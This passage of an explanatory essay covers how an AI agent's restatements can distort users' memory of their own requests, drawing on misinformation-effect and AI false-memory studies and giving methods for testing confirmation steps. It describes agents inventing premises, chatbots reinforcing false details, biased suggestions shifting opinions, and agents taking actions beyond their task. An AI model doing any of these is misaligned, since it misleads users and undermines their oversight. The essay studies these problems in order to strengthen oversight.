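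The second rate is likely to be lower, partly because users who don't read restatements will miss the change both times. The other reason is that by the second confirmation, the user remembers the original request less well and has since read the agent's version. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s as the misinformation effect, which Loftus produced by asking people about a nonexistent barn.

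### The stop sign experiment

In most experiments on the misinformation effect, people witness an event, usually in slides or on film, then read or hear an account of it that contains a false detail, and finally take a memory test. For the user of an agent, the request corresponds to the event, the restatement to the false account, and the next confirmation to the memory test.

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides of a car accident. A red Datsun stopped at a sign, then turned and hit a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a yield sign, and the rest saw a stop sign. Right afterwards, the students answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign or the yield sign. For 100 of them, this question mentioned the sign they had not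 seen. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen.

Among students whose question contained the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with only 41% of those whose question contained the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. FORRT's catalogue entry for *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025, and records it as successful.

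In a larger experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied when students read the false detail. Most students took the test between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. Among them, 46% of those who read the misleading question straight after the slides chose the right sign, compared with 31.5% of those who read it just before the test. By then, many of them probably had little memory of the sign to check the question against, since students who read nothing about the sign were guessing after two days.

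If the same applies to requests, a restatement that appears seconds after the user's message does less harm than one in a report a week later. But Dooling and Christiaansen had found the opposite pattern with stories about famous people, and neither team could explain the difference.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to what they had seen. Reading anything about the sign, true or false, made them more confident. When the false detail came late, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A user who feels sure they asked for somewhere cheap may therefore feel that way because the agent said so.

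### What happens to the original memory

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these errors.

| Explanation | What happened to the memory of the stop sign | Harbour Room equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The yield sign replaced it | "Twelve" has replaced "about twelve" for good |
| Blocking | It survives, but the yield sign comes to mind first | The user thinks of "twelve" but could recall "about" with a reminder |
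| Gap filling | There was no memory, so the yield sign filled the gap | The user had no view on price, so "too expensive" becomes the reason |
| Wrong source | The person remembers a yield sign but not that it came from a question | The user remembers "cheaper" and thinks they typed it |

People might also remember the right sign but go along with the wrong one to please the experimenter. To test this, Loftus and colleagues told 90 students after the test that their question might have contained the wrong sign, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the question had mentioned. Seventeen students had read the wrong sign and chosen it in the test. Only two of them (12%) now answered both questions correctly. If most of the 17 had just been going along, more of them should have done so.

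Gap filling is harder to rule out. When another 90 students filled in a diagram of the accident straight after the slides, 45% drew or named the right sign. The figure was 52–60% when the diagram included a car near the junction to draw attention to it. Loftus and colleagues conclude that at least half of the students had taken in the sign, but that leaves many who may have had no memory of it to overwrite.

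McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the standard test can't show whether misinformation damages the original memory. In that test, people might see a hammer, read about a screwdriver, and then choose between the two. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead had people choose between the hammer and something new, such as a wrench.

In a made-up example with 100 people in each group, 40 people in the first group remember the hammer and the other 60 guess. Half of the guesses are right, so 70 people answer correctly. The second group reads about the screwdriver without losing any memory of the hammer, so 40 people still remember it. But half of the other 60 remember reading "screwdriver" and choose that. Only 30 people are left to guess, so 55 answer correctly. The table adds a third group in which half of the people who remembered the hammer have lost that memory.

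| Correct answers out of 100 | Hammer or screwdriver? | Hammer or wrench? |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, memory of the hammer intact | 55 | 70 |
| Misled, half of the memories lost | 40 | 60 |

Both misled groups score lower on the standard test, so it can't distinguish between them. The changed test can, because nobody has read about a wrench. When McCloskey and Zaragoza used it, misled people did about as well as everyone else, which matches the second row. In a later experiment, misled people were again as accurate but took longer to answer, so the false detail seems to interfere with memory even when it doesn't erase it.

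This is encouraging for designers. If the original memory often survives, showing users their own words may bring it back.

When an AI invents a premise, the user has no original memory of it to recover. The closest evidence comes from Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*. They showed 180 students slides of a wallet theft, then had half of them read a description with nine false details. Two of these were pure additions, a display of shoes in a shop window and green vegetables in the victim's shopping bag. Later, 24% of the misled students said they had seen the shoes in the slides and 32% said they had seen the vegetables, compared with 8% of the other students for each. Most misled students therefore didn't adopt a given addition, but they were three to four times as likely as the others to report it.

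### Remembering where an idea came from

*Source monitoring* means judging where a remembered item came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the main theory of it in 1993. They proposed that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, rather than storing a label such as "I read this" with each memory. These qualities include how the item looked or sounded, when and where it happened, what the person felt, and whether they remember working it out. If these clues are too weak, people go by how familiar the item seems or how easily it comes to mind.

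A user who typed "somewhere quieter" may remember choosing those words. They have no memory of choosing "cheaper", which the agent added in its restatement, and this should help them realise that the word wasn't theirs. But a week later they may have forgotten how they wrote the request, and "cheaper" may seem as familiar as "quieter".

Asking people where a detail came from may help. In the wallet study's two-option test, misled students made errors on 44% of the altered details, compared with 29% for the others. When the researchers then asked where each false detail had appeared, misled students said 30% of them came from the slides, compared with 23% for the others. The gap between the groups fell from 15 points to 7. Some of that drop may be due to the order of the tests, since students could say they remembered a detail from the first test. Still, asking users "Did you ask for a cheaper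 room, or did I suggest it?" might prompt more thought than asking "Do you still want a cheaper room?"

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remember which ideas were theirs and which came from AI. The 184 participants thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose text they had to copy. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea, and each sentence, alone or with AI support.

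| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | People who remembered the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | Person | 38% |

In estimates from a statistical model, people who had written their own sentence about an AI's idea claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the test showed them only the sentence. If they recognised it as theirs, they may have assumed that the idea was too.

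Users can easily end up in the same position. Suppose the agent writes that it will look for a cheaper room, and the user replies, "Yes, ideally under £30 a head." The user has added a detail to the agent's invented requirement, and a week later they may remember the whole budget as their own idea. In the study mentioned earlier, repeating a computer's suggestions reduced memory biases, but people in that study repeated the suggestions word for word instead of building on them.

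Participants also said they had worked on sentences they had never seen. Zindulka and colleagues mixed in 20 sentences that other people could have written. Participants claimed 18% of those about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on, even though each sentence about a familiar problem contained a distinctive made-up name that should have made it easy to reject. Users could misremember an invented premise about their own task in the same way, because it also fits the topic.

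People overestimated their performance by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They were working on problems the researchers had chosen, with nothing at stake, and had to keep track of 40 ideas. Someone arranging a single booking would probably remember more.

### Noticing the conflict

People are less likely to adopt a false detail if they notice at the time that it conflicts with what they remember. Tousignant and colleagues call this *discrepancy detection* and use it to explain several earlier results. On their account, people adopt false details more often after a long delay because they remember less that could conflict with them, and more often when the detail is in a minor clause because they pay it less attention. People adopt fewer false details after a warning because they read more carefully.

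To test the idea, 120 students watched the wallet theft and read a description with one false detail, which gave the victim's friend black hair instead of red. The students read one sentence at a time at their own speed, believing they were there to judge the writing. An experimenter then asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies. Of the slower half of readers, 12% mentioned the hair, compared with 2% of the faster half.

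Slow readers may also be more careful in other ways, so the researchers told another 90 students to read either slowly or quickly. Of those told to read slowly, 11% mentioned the hair, compared with none of those told to read quickly. In a final experiment with 180 students, those told to read slowly were also less likely to adopt the false detail.

Slow reading helped, but nearly nine in ten slow readers still didn't mention the change. They had no reason to expect a mistake, and they were thinking about style. Users who read a restatement to find out what the agent will do next may be in a similar state of mind.

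Missing a conflict doesn't guarantee a false memory. In the first experiment, the misled students got the hair colour wrong 48% of the time, and the others 26%. So about half of the misled students still answered correctly, far more than the 7% who reported the conflict in the second experiment. Some of the students who answered correctly were guessing, and others may never have taken in the word "black".

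People who notice a conflict between their memory and new information can still end up remembering wrongly, because some decide that the new information must be right and that they misremembered. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments blamed themselves in much the same way. A user who sees "for twelve" may briefly think they wrote "about twelve", then decide that the agent must have copied it from their message.

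### Chatbots that plant false details

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a conversation with an AI produces more false memories than a list of questions. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then answered a survey of 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Another quarter got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

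A third group got the questions from a chatbot based on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers instructed it to confirm answers that fitted the false details and cast doubt on answers that contradicted them. If someone agreed about the camera, it might say they were correct and explain why the footage of the car could be important. The control group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

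| Group | False details accepted the same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |

Each percentage is the average share of the false details that people accepted. People who talked to the commenting chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes this as the share of users who were misled, but that share could be much higher or lower. Any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale, even a hesitant one, counted as a false memory.

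The scripted chatbot and the survey gave similar results on the first day, so the chat format by itself made little difference. The extra errors seem to have come from the comments. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. In the test, the participant reported having seen it.

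An ordinary agent isn't instructed to mislead anyone, but after inventing a premise it may confirm and build on it, for instance by writing, "I've ruled out the Anchor because it's as expensive as the Harbour Room." Comments like this could strengthen a false memory in the same way.

After a week, the group that used the commenting chatbot still had more false memories than the control group, but the gap had shrunk from about 26 points to 16. The chatbot group's rate had barely changed, while the control group's had almost doubled. The first memory test had exposed the control group to some of the false details by asking, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. Those questions alone may have caused some false memories.

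Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the commenting chatbot as in the control group. This result is weaker than it sounds. Confidence in each false memory was scored from 1 to 3, but the control group averaged only 0.475, so cases without a false memory must have counted as zero. The average would therefore rise with the number of false memories, even if nobody felt surer about any of them.

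In a second experiment, the same laboratory used text, which is closer to an agent's restatement than video is. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article on a Thai election, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read an AI-written summary of it, some discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed false details with true ones. In the test, people said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

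People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points, recognised the fewest true ones and were the least confident in their memories overall. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

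Reading a misleading summary is like reading an altered restatement once, while discussing the article is more like working with an agent that keeps repeating its invented premise. If the comparison holds, most of the memory distortion may come from the conversation after the restatement. That would be another reason to catch the change when the user is first asked to confirm the restatement.

### How a request differs from a witnessed event

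Nobody appears to have run the three-stage experiment on people's own requests to an agent. In the nearest studies, researchers altered people's own answers. In the two online experiments by Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus, people's later memories tended to move towards the altered answers. In the kidnapping study, even people who corrected an altered answer moved slightly towards it. Stille and colleagues caution that such shifts could come from how people choose to answer rather than from a lasting change in memory. They suggest that warning people before the final test could help separate the two explanations.

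In some ways, users should do better than witnesses. They usually care more about the result and can often reread the request. People also tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read (the *generation effect*).

In other ways, a request is easier to confuse with a false account. The students in the stop sign experiment saw pictures and read words, so the two memories probably felt different. A request and its restatement are both short texts that appear in the same window, seconds apart. Zindulka and colleagues explain that producing something yourself can even make its source harder to remember if it closely resembles someone else's material. In an experiment they cite, people who alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences later misjudged the source of much of the material.

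A request can also change, unlike a past event. A user who spends an hour reading about cheaper rooms may start to want one. They might then approve the new venue even if they remembered their original message perfectly.

### Warnings before and after

Warning people before they read an account with false details can prevent much of the misinformation effect. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* compares 22 people who got no warning with 21 who did. Without a warning, people chose the false detail on 52% of the questions where the account had misled them and 18% of those where it had been neutral, a gap of 34 points. With a warning, the figures were 29% and 20%, a gap of 9 points. When the account had been right, warned people were about as accurate (78%) as unwarned people (82%), so they didn't seem to reject everything they had read.

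Warnings can also work after people have read the false account. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, which found that warnings reduce the misinformation effect. Some warnings mention that an account may contain errors, and others describe its source as incompetent or untrustworthy. *Enlightenment warnings*, which tell participants the real purpose of the experiment, are especially effective.

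If a late warning improves people's memory, the false detail can't have completely overwritten the original. But warnings rarely remove all of the false detail's effect. According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, they are less likely to do so when the detail comes to mind easily or fits plausibly into the original event, and an invented premise often does both.

These results probably overstate how well a general warning would work in a product. Participants got one warning shortly before or after one account, whereas users of an agent may see "AI can make mistakes" every day and stop noticing it. A specific correction is closer to an enlightenment warning. For example, an agent could write, "I was wrong when I said earlier that you had approved the cancellation fee." But the agent has to find the error first, so such corrections can only support the other remedies.

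Warnings may not help if the agent has changed what the user wants. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested a related problem in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They had 2,582 people write short essays, some with an AI that suggested the next few words. The researchers had instructed the AI to favour one side.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who got biased AI suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who didn't accept any suggestions. Showing people the same arguments as a list before they wrote had a smaller effect.

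In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. They warned some people about the AI's bias before the writing task and told others right after it, but neither reduced the shift in opinions. Most people who saw the AI's suggestions thought it was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

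These experiments measured opinions, not memory, which may explain why the warnings failed. A warned witness can go back to their memory of the accident, but someone asked for an opinion may form one on the spot from whatever arguments come to mind, and a warning doesn't remove those arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggest that a warning might need to appear beside each biased suggestion to work.

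An agent needs different remedies for the two kinds of change. Warnings and reminders may help a user who misremembers approving the fee, but they may do little for one who has come to believe that the Harbour Room was too expensive.

### Asking first and keeping the original words

Asking about an important detail before showing the agent's version might also strengthen the user's memory. The stop sign experiments offer slight support for this. At test delays of 20 minutes and one day, among students who got no information about the sign, those who answered the other questions right after the slides did about 15 points better than those who answered them later. Across all the delays, the difference could have been due to chance.

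In other experiments, published in 2009, the psychologists Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found that testing people's memory of a film before exposing them to false details made them more likely to adopt those details. The early test apparently helped them learn the new information. An agent that asks "How many guests?" and then displays the wrong number could have the same effect.

The safest reason to ask first is therefore that it creates a record of the answer, which won't change even if the user's memory does. Users can also make their own record. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, writes down his thoughts before using AI.

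The original request is usually already on record because the user typed it. Each time the interface asks the user to confirm a new plan, it should compare the plan with that message, not with the last restatement. Otherwise, once the user misses a change, later plans will be judged against the changed version. If the software compacts the conversation, it can still keep the user's messages in full for them to see.

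Few people will look up the original if they feel sure they remember it, and the stop sign and AI memory experiments both suggest that people can feel sure when they are wrong. So the interface should show the original by default. Zindulka and colleagues describe two research systems that do something similar for other kinds of work. HaLLMark keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb uses colours to separate human ideas from AI ones.

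The record also needs to show how each requirement entered the task. In the Harbour Room example, it might look like this a week later:

| Requirement | Where it came from | Exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter | User's first message | "find somewhere quieter" |
| Cheaper | Agent's restatement, which the user accepted | "a cheaper, quieter room" |
| Under £30 a head | User's reply to the restatement | "ideally under £30 a head" |

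Logging all three simply as "user requirements" would repeat the mistake of the people who claimed an AI's idea as their own after writing a sentence about it. If the log shows the source of each, the user can see that they set a price limit only after the agent brought up price, and can decide whether they still want it.

Exact records matter most in a dispute. A user might sign a purchase mandate containing the agent's version of the request, then complain a month later. If they now remember the request as the mandate describes it, their agreement adds little evidence that the mandate was right. Their original timestamped messages are much better evidence. Similarly, an assistant that stores the memory "prefers cheaper venues" should also save the message it relied on, so that the user can see whether they ever expressed that preference.

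## Testing a confirmation step with planted changes

Researchers have tested most of the remedies so far on ballots, trivia questions, films or finished work, but not on an agent's restatement of a user's own request, so a team that builds a confirmation step has to test its own design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether people can oversee an AI system. An auditor can go through a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button, or researchers can run an experiment to see whether people catch the system's mistakes. A checklist takes little effort, but a step that doesn't work can still pass it. An experiment needs people who know how to run one, and the team may have to repeat it whenever the system changes.

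For a confirmation step, the experiment could go like this:

1. Ask people to write requests for things they want done, in their own words. Choose requests that contain conditions, estimates or limits, since "rename this file" leaves little to alter.
2. Have the agent restate each request faithfully, then make a copy with one planted change. Rotate through the five kinds in the Harbour Room example: an invented reason, an added requirement, a dropped condition, a hardened estimate and an invented approval.
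3. Show each person about 20 restatements, and pick one at random to be the altered version.
4. Tell people that the study is about how well the assistant handles everyday tasks.
5. Record separately whether they read each restatement, whether they objected, and whether the corrected version matches their request.
6. Afterwards, ask what they noticed. Start with an open question, and end by showing all 20 restatements and asking which were wrong.
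7. Explain the planted change, show people their original words and let them withdraw their data.

Before the session, someone who doesn't know which restatement contains the planted change should check both against the original request, because the agent may have accidentally altered the "faithful" one.

The team needs both the records from step 5 and the answers from step 6 to work out the three factors of the correction rate, because people who report an error once don't always report it again. In the Ann Arbor group that did best, 18 people told a poll worker about the error, but only 15 described it correctly in the survey that Bernhard and colleagues gave them minutes later.

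The team should also log what the agent does after the user approves. In early research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent had described.

Some planted changes will happen to be true. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Among those who had to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many may have welcomed the call, so Yan separates what the task authorised from what the person would have wanted. A team can do the same by asking participants at the end whether each planted detail was right, and reporting the correct ones separately.

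### Why planted changes should be rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched screens for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but not clearly worse at telling whether one was there. The shift in willingness may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. It was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, so a test should save that information for the end. These results come from people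 searching images. Reading may work differently, but a team has no reason to assume so.

Existing studies plant changes far more often than most agents would make them. Wu asked people to explain only ten of their choices, including all four that had been swapped, so four of the ten pages they wrote about were false. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions were ones the agent shouldn't have taken. If rarity matters as much for restatements as for images, people would catch a smaller share of errors in daily use than in these studies.

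Planted changes can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, most of which contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. A team that plants mostly false approvals may therefore train people to spot false approvals but not dropped conditions.

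### Consent and harm

If a participant misses an invented approval, the agent could spend £40 of someone's money on a fee. The test software should therefore prevent altered restatements from affecting real bookings, payments or files. If participants' requests are real, the agent can carry out the original version after the debriefing.

Hiding the study's purpose is a mild deception, and participants can consent to it only in general terms. Wu gave everyone a written explanation afterwards, paid them regardless and offered to delete their data, though nobody asked for this. In a study of restatements, the explanation should name the exact change, because "Some of the text contained errors" could leave a participant believing that they had complained about the price.

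Planting changes in a live product is harder to justify. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest putting known errors, or *canaries*, into an agent's output to check whether the people overseeing it are still paying attention. Someone who misses one could take a break or be retrained. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system already used in airports, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells screeners who spot one that it was a test. An agent could respond to a careless approval with "That version contained a deliberate mistake, and I haven't booked anything."

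Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse them in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Users might get good at recognising canaries without getting better at catching real errors.

Employers have learned some of this from sending staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal information. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues asked 793 people to judge imagined campaigns. Participants found a campaign more acceptable if employees had agreed to it beforehand, and less acceptable if clicking the link could lead to an interview or dismissal. One newspaper company caused public outrage with a test email that promised bonuses of up to $10,000 after years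 of layoffs and pay cuts. Staff may also be too embarrassed to discuss their mistakes. In Distler (2023), *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, the participants who fell for the email told nobody. A team should therefore debrief everyone without waiting to be asked.

In a live product, it is decent to ask users' permission before planting changes, but asking tells them to expect mistakes. The results then show how well people notice changes when they know they may be tested.

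A team can avoid deceiving users by waiting for the agent's own errors and checking whether users corrected them, but this is slow. If the agent alters 1% of its restatements, reviewers have to compare about 5,900 restatements with the original requests to find 59 altered ones.

### Why false alarms count

A design that helps people catch errors can also cause false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and that the only one that worked also increased false alarms.

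The test therefore needs two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of altered restatements that people object to, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful ones they object to. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI, combines the two into a measure called d′ ("d-prime") of how well people tell one kind from the other:

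d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. With 40% hits and 10% false alarms, d′ = z(40%) − z(10%) = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. People who object equally often to altered and faithful restatements have a d′ of 0.

Suppose a redesign raises hits to 70% and false alarms to 31%, leaving d′ almost unchanged at 1.02. Users catch more changes, but only because they are more willing to object. The redesign may still be worthwhile before a large payment, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

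For comparison, people in Yan's study who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They judged one plainly described action at a time, so it would probably be harder to notice that a restatement had dropped the word "about".

The formula fails if either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Caruso and colleagues use a standard fix that replaces 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. If nobody objected to any of 50 faithful restatements, the false-alarm rate would be set to 1%. If each person sees only one altered restatement, a team can calculate d′ for the group but not for individuals.

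Most objections can be mistaken even when d′ is respectable. This would happen, for example, if an agent altered 5% of its restatements and users had the 40% and 10% rates above.

| | Restatements | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 50 | 20 |
| Faithful | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

Only 20 of the 115 objections, or 17%, are justified. With the redesign, the share would be about 11%. A false alarm takes up a few seconds of the user's time if the agent responds by asking what is wrong, but an agent that guesses at a new interpretation may replace a correct restatement with a wrong one.

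### How many people to test

Suppose a team wants to claim that users catch at least 95% of altered restatements. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of users catching all of n independent alterations would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.85%. So if users catch all 59, the team can make the claim with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Trials needed with no misses |
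|---|---|
| At least 80% caught | 14 |
| At least 90% caught | 29 |
| At least 95% caught | 59 |
| At least 99% caught | 299 |

For the 95% claim, a plan that allows one miss needs 93 trials, and one that allows two needs 124. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials until the result passes invalidates the confidence level. Even if users catch 99% of changes, there is a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials, so a good interface can easily fail a plan that allows none.

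An overall claim can also hide that people are worse at catching one kind of change. If the 59 trials include 12 dropped conditions and people catch all 12, the team can claim a catch rate of only about 78% for dropped conditions. To claim 95% for each of the five kinds, the team needs 59 trials of each, or 295 in total.

These figures assume that each trial is independent, which isn't true if the same person provides several. Someone who skips one restatement will probably skip the next. The *design effect* estimates how much this matters:

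design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of altered restatements per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

If objections in Wu's study had been spread at random, about 34 of the 50 people would have missed all four swaps, but 39 did. Wu doesn't report ρ, but the published counts imply a value between about 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 200 swaps give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The confidence interval for acceptance would widen from 86–94% to roughly 84–95%.

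With the same design effect, using four altered restatements per person would raise the requirement from 59 trials to about 113, which would take 29 people. If only one restatement in 20 is altered, each person would have to read 80 restatements. Using one altered restatement per person would take 59 people but about half as much reading in total.

Most teams will compare two imperfect designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 25% and 50%, they need about 58 people per design, with each person seeing one altered restatement. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% takes about 388 people per design.

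### What happens to 1,000 requests

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and alters 50 of them. A weak confirmation step would restate the request in a paragraph above an "OK" button. A stronger one would put each detail on its own line beside the user's words and ask the user to check them.

| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| P(read) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(notice, given read) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
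| P(correct, given noticed) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correction rate | 12% | 68.4% |
| Altered requests corrected | 6 | 34 |
| Altered requests that go ahead | 44 | 16 |
| False alarms (2% and 5% of 950) | 19 | 48 |

If the team with the weak design raised only reading, to 0.90, 39 altered requests would still go ahead. Raising only noticing, to 0.80, would leave 34, and raising only correcting, to 0.95, would leave 43. The three separate gains add up to about 16 more requests stopped, but making all three improvements at once would stop 28 more, because the factors multiply.

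Even with the strong design, 16 altered requests get through. If the agent altered half as many restatements, eight would get through, and users would not have to do anything extra.

### Setting a target

The EU's AI Act says that oversight of high-risk AI systems should be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Most booking agents probably don't count as high-risk under the Act, but the principle is sensible for any confirmation step. A team can turn it into a number by deciding how many altered requests it can accept:

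correction rate needed = 1 − (acceptable rate ÷ alteration rate)

The acceptable rates below are only examples.

| Action | Acceptable per 1,000 | Correction rate needed if the agent alters 5% | If it alters 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file, easily undone | 40 | 20% | None |
| Booking a table, free to cancel | 10 | 80% | None |
| Paying a £40 fee | 2 | 96% | 80% |
| Deleting the only copy of some photographs | 0.1 | 99.8% | 99% |

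People have come close to the rate in the bottom row only under ideal conditions, as when voters in Houston checked a printout against a list line by line. Most teams also couldn't verify such a rate, because supporting a claim of 99.8% takes almost 1,500 trials without a miss. For deletions, the team should rely mainly on backups, a delay before the deletion becomes final, or limits that the agent can't change.

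The target detection rate also depends on how many complaints it takes to trigger action. Bernhard and colleagues calculated this for an election with a 0.5% margin in which an attacker alters just enough ballots to change the result. Voters need to catch more than 29% of altered ballots if complaints from 0.1% of voters start an investigation, and more than 80% if officials will rerun the election only after complaints from 1% of voters. A developer could likewise set a low threshold for investigating complaints about restatements.

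Applying the strictest target to every action would probably backfire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### How a test can mislead

Participants may guess the purpose of the test. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people sorted 50 emails in a role play, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. Those who knew took longer and were better at telling phishing emails from real ones. Because they weren't just more suspicious, a team can't rely on a high false-alarm rate to show that participants were on guard. The team can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and report the results with and without those who guessed.

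Giving participants a researcher's task instead of their own could make them more or less likely to notice a planted change. They may check unfamiliar details with unusual care, or they may not care whether a fictional dinner is for twelve or thirteen. The stakes are also low, since nobody actually pays a simulated fee. Realistic details help somewhat. Bernhard and colleagues made their polling place realistic enough that several people asked whether there was an election they hadn't heard about.

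Any design looks good if the planted changes are obvious. In Yan's study, the same people using the same interface blocked 12% of the calls to the airport but 79% of the public posts about travelling. A team could get almost any result it wanted by choosing which changes to plant. The safest changes to use are the agent's own logged mistakes, in roughly the proportions it makes them. If the agent usually turns "about twelve" into "twelve", a team would learn little about the product from a test that turns it into "forty".

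Excluding careless participants can bias the result too. Online studies often screen out inattentive participants, but *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) warns that this may remove people security research needs to include. A confirmation step also has to work for people who aren't concentrating.

Users' opinions of a design can be misleading too. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for what the agent could do. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for those asked to approve each action, but they didn't clearly feel less in control. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, but people thought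 "what if" questions were more helpful.

A single session can't measure habituation, so the team should also repeat the test with people who have used the product for several weeks.
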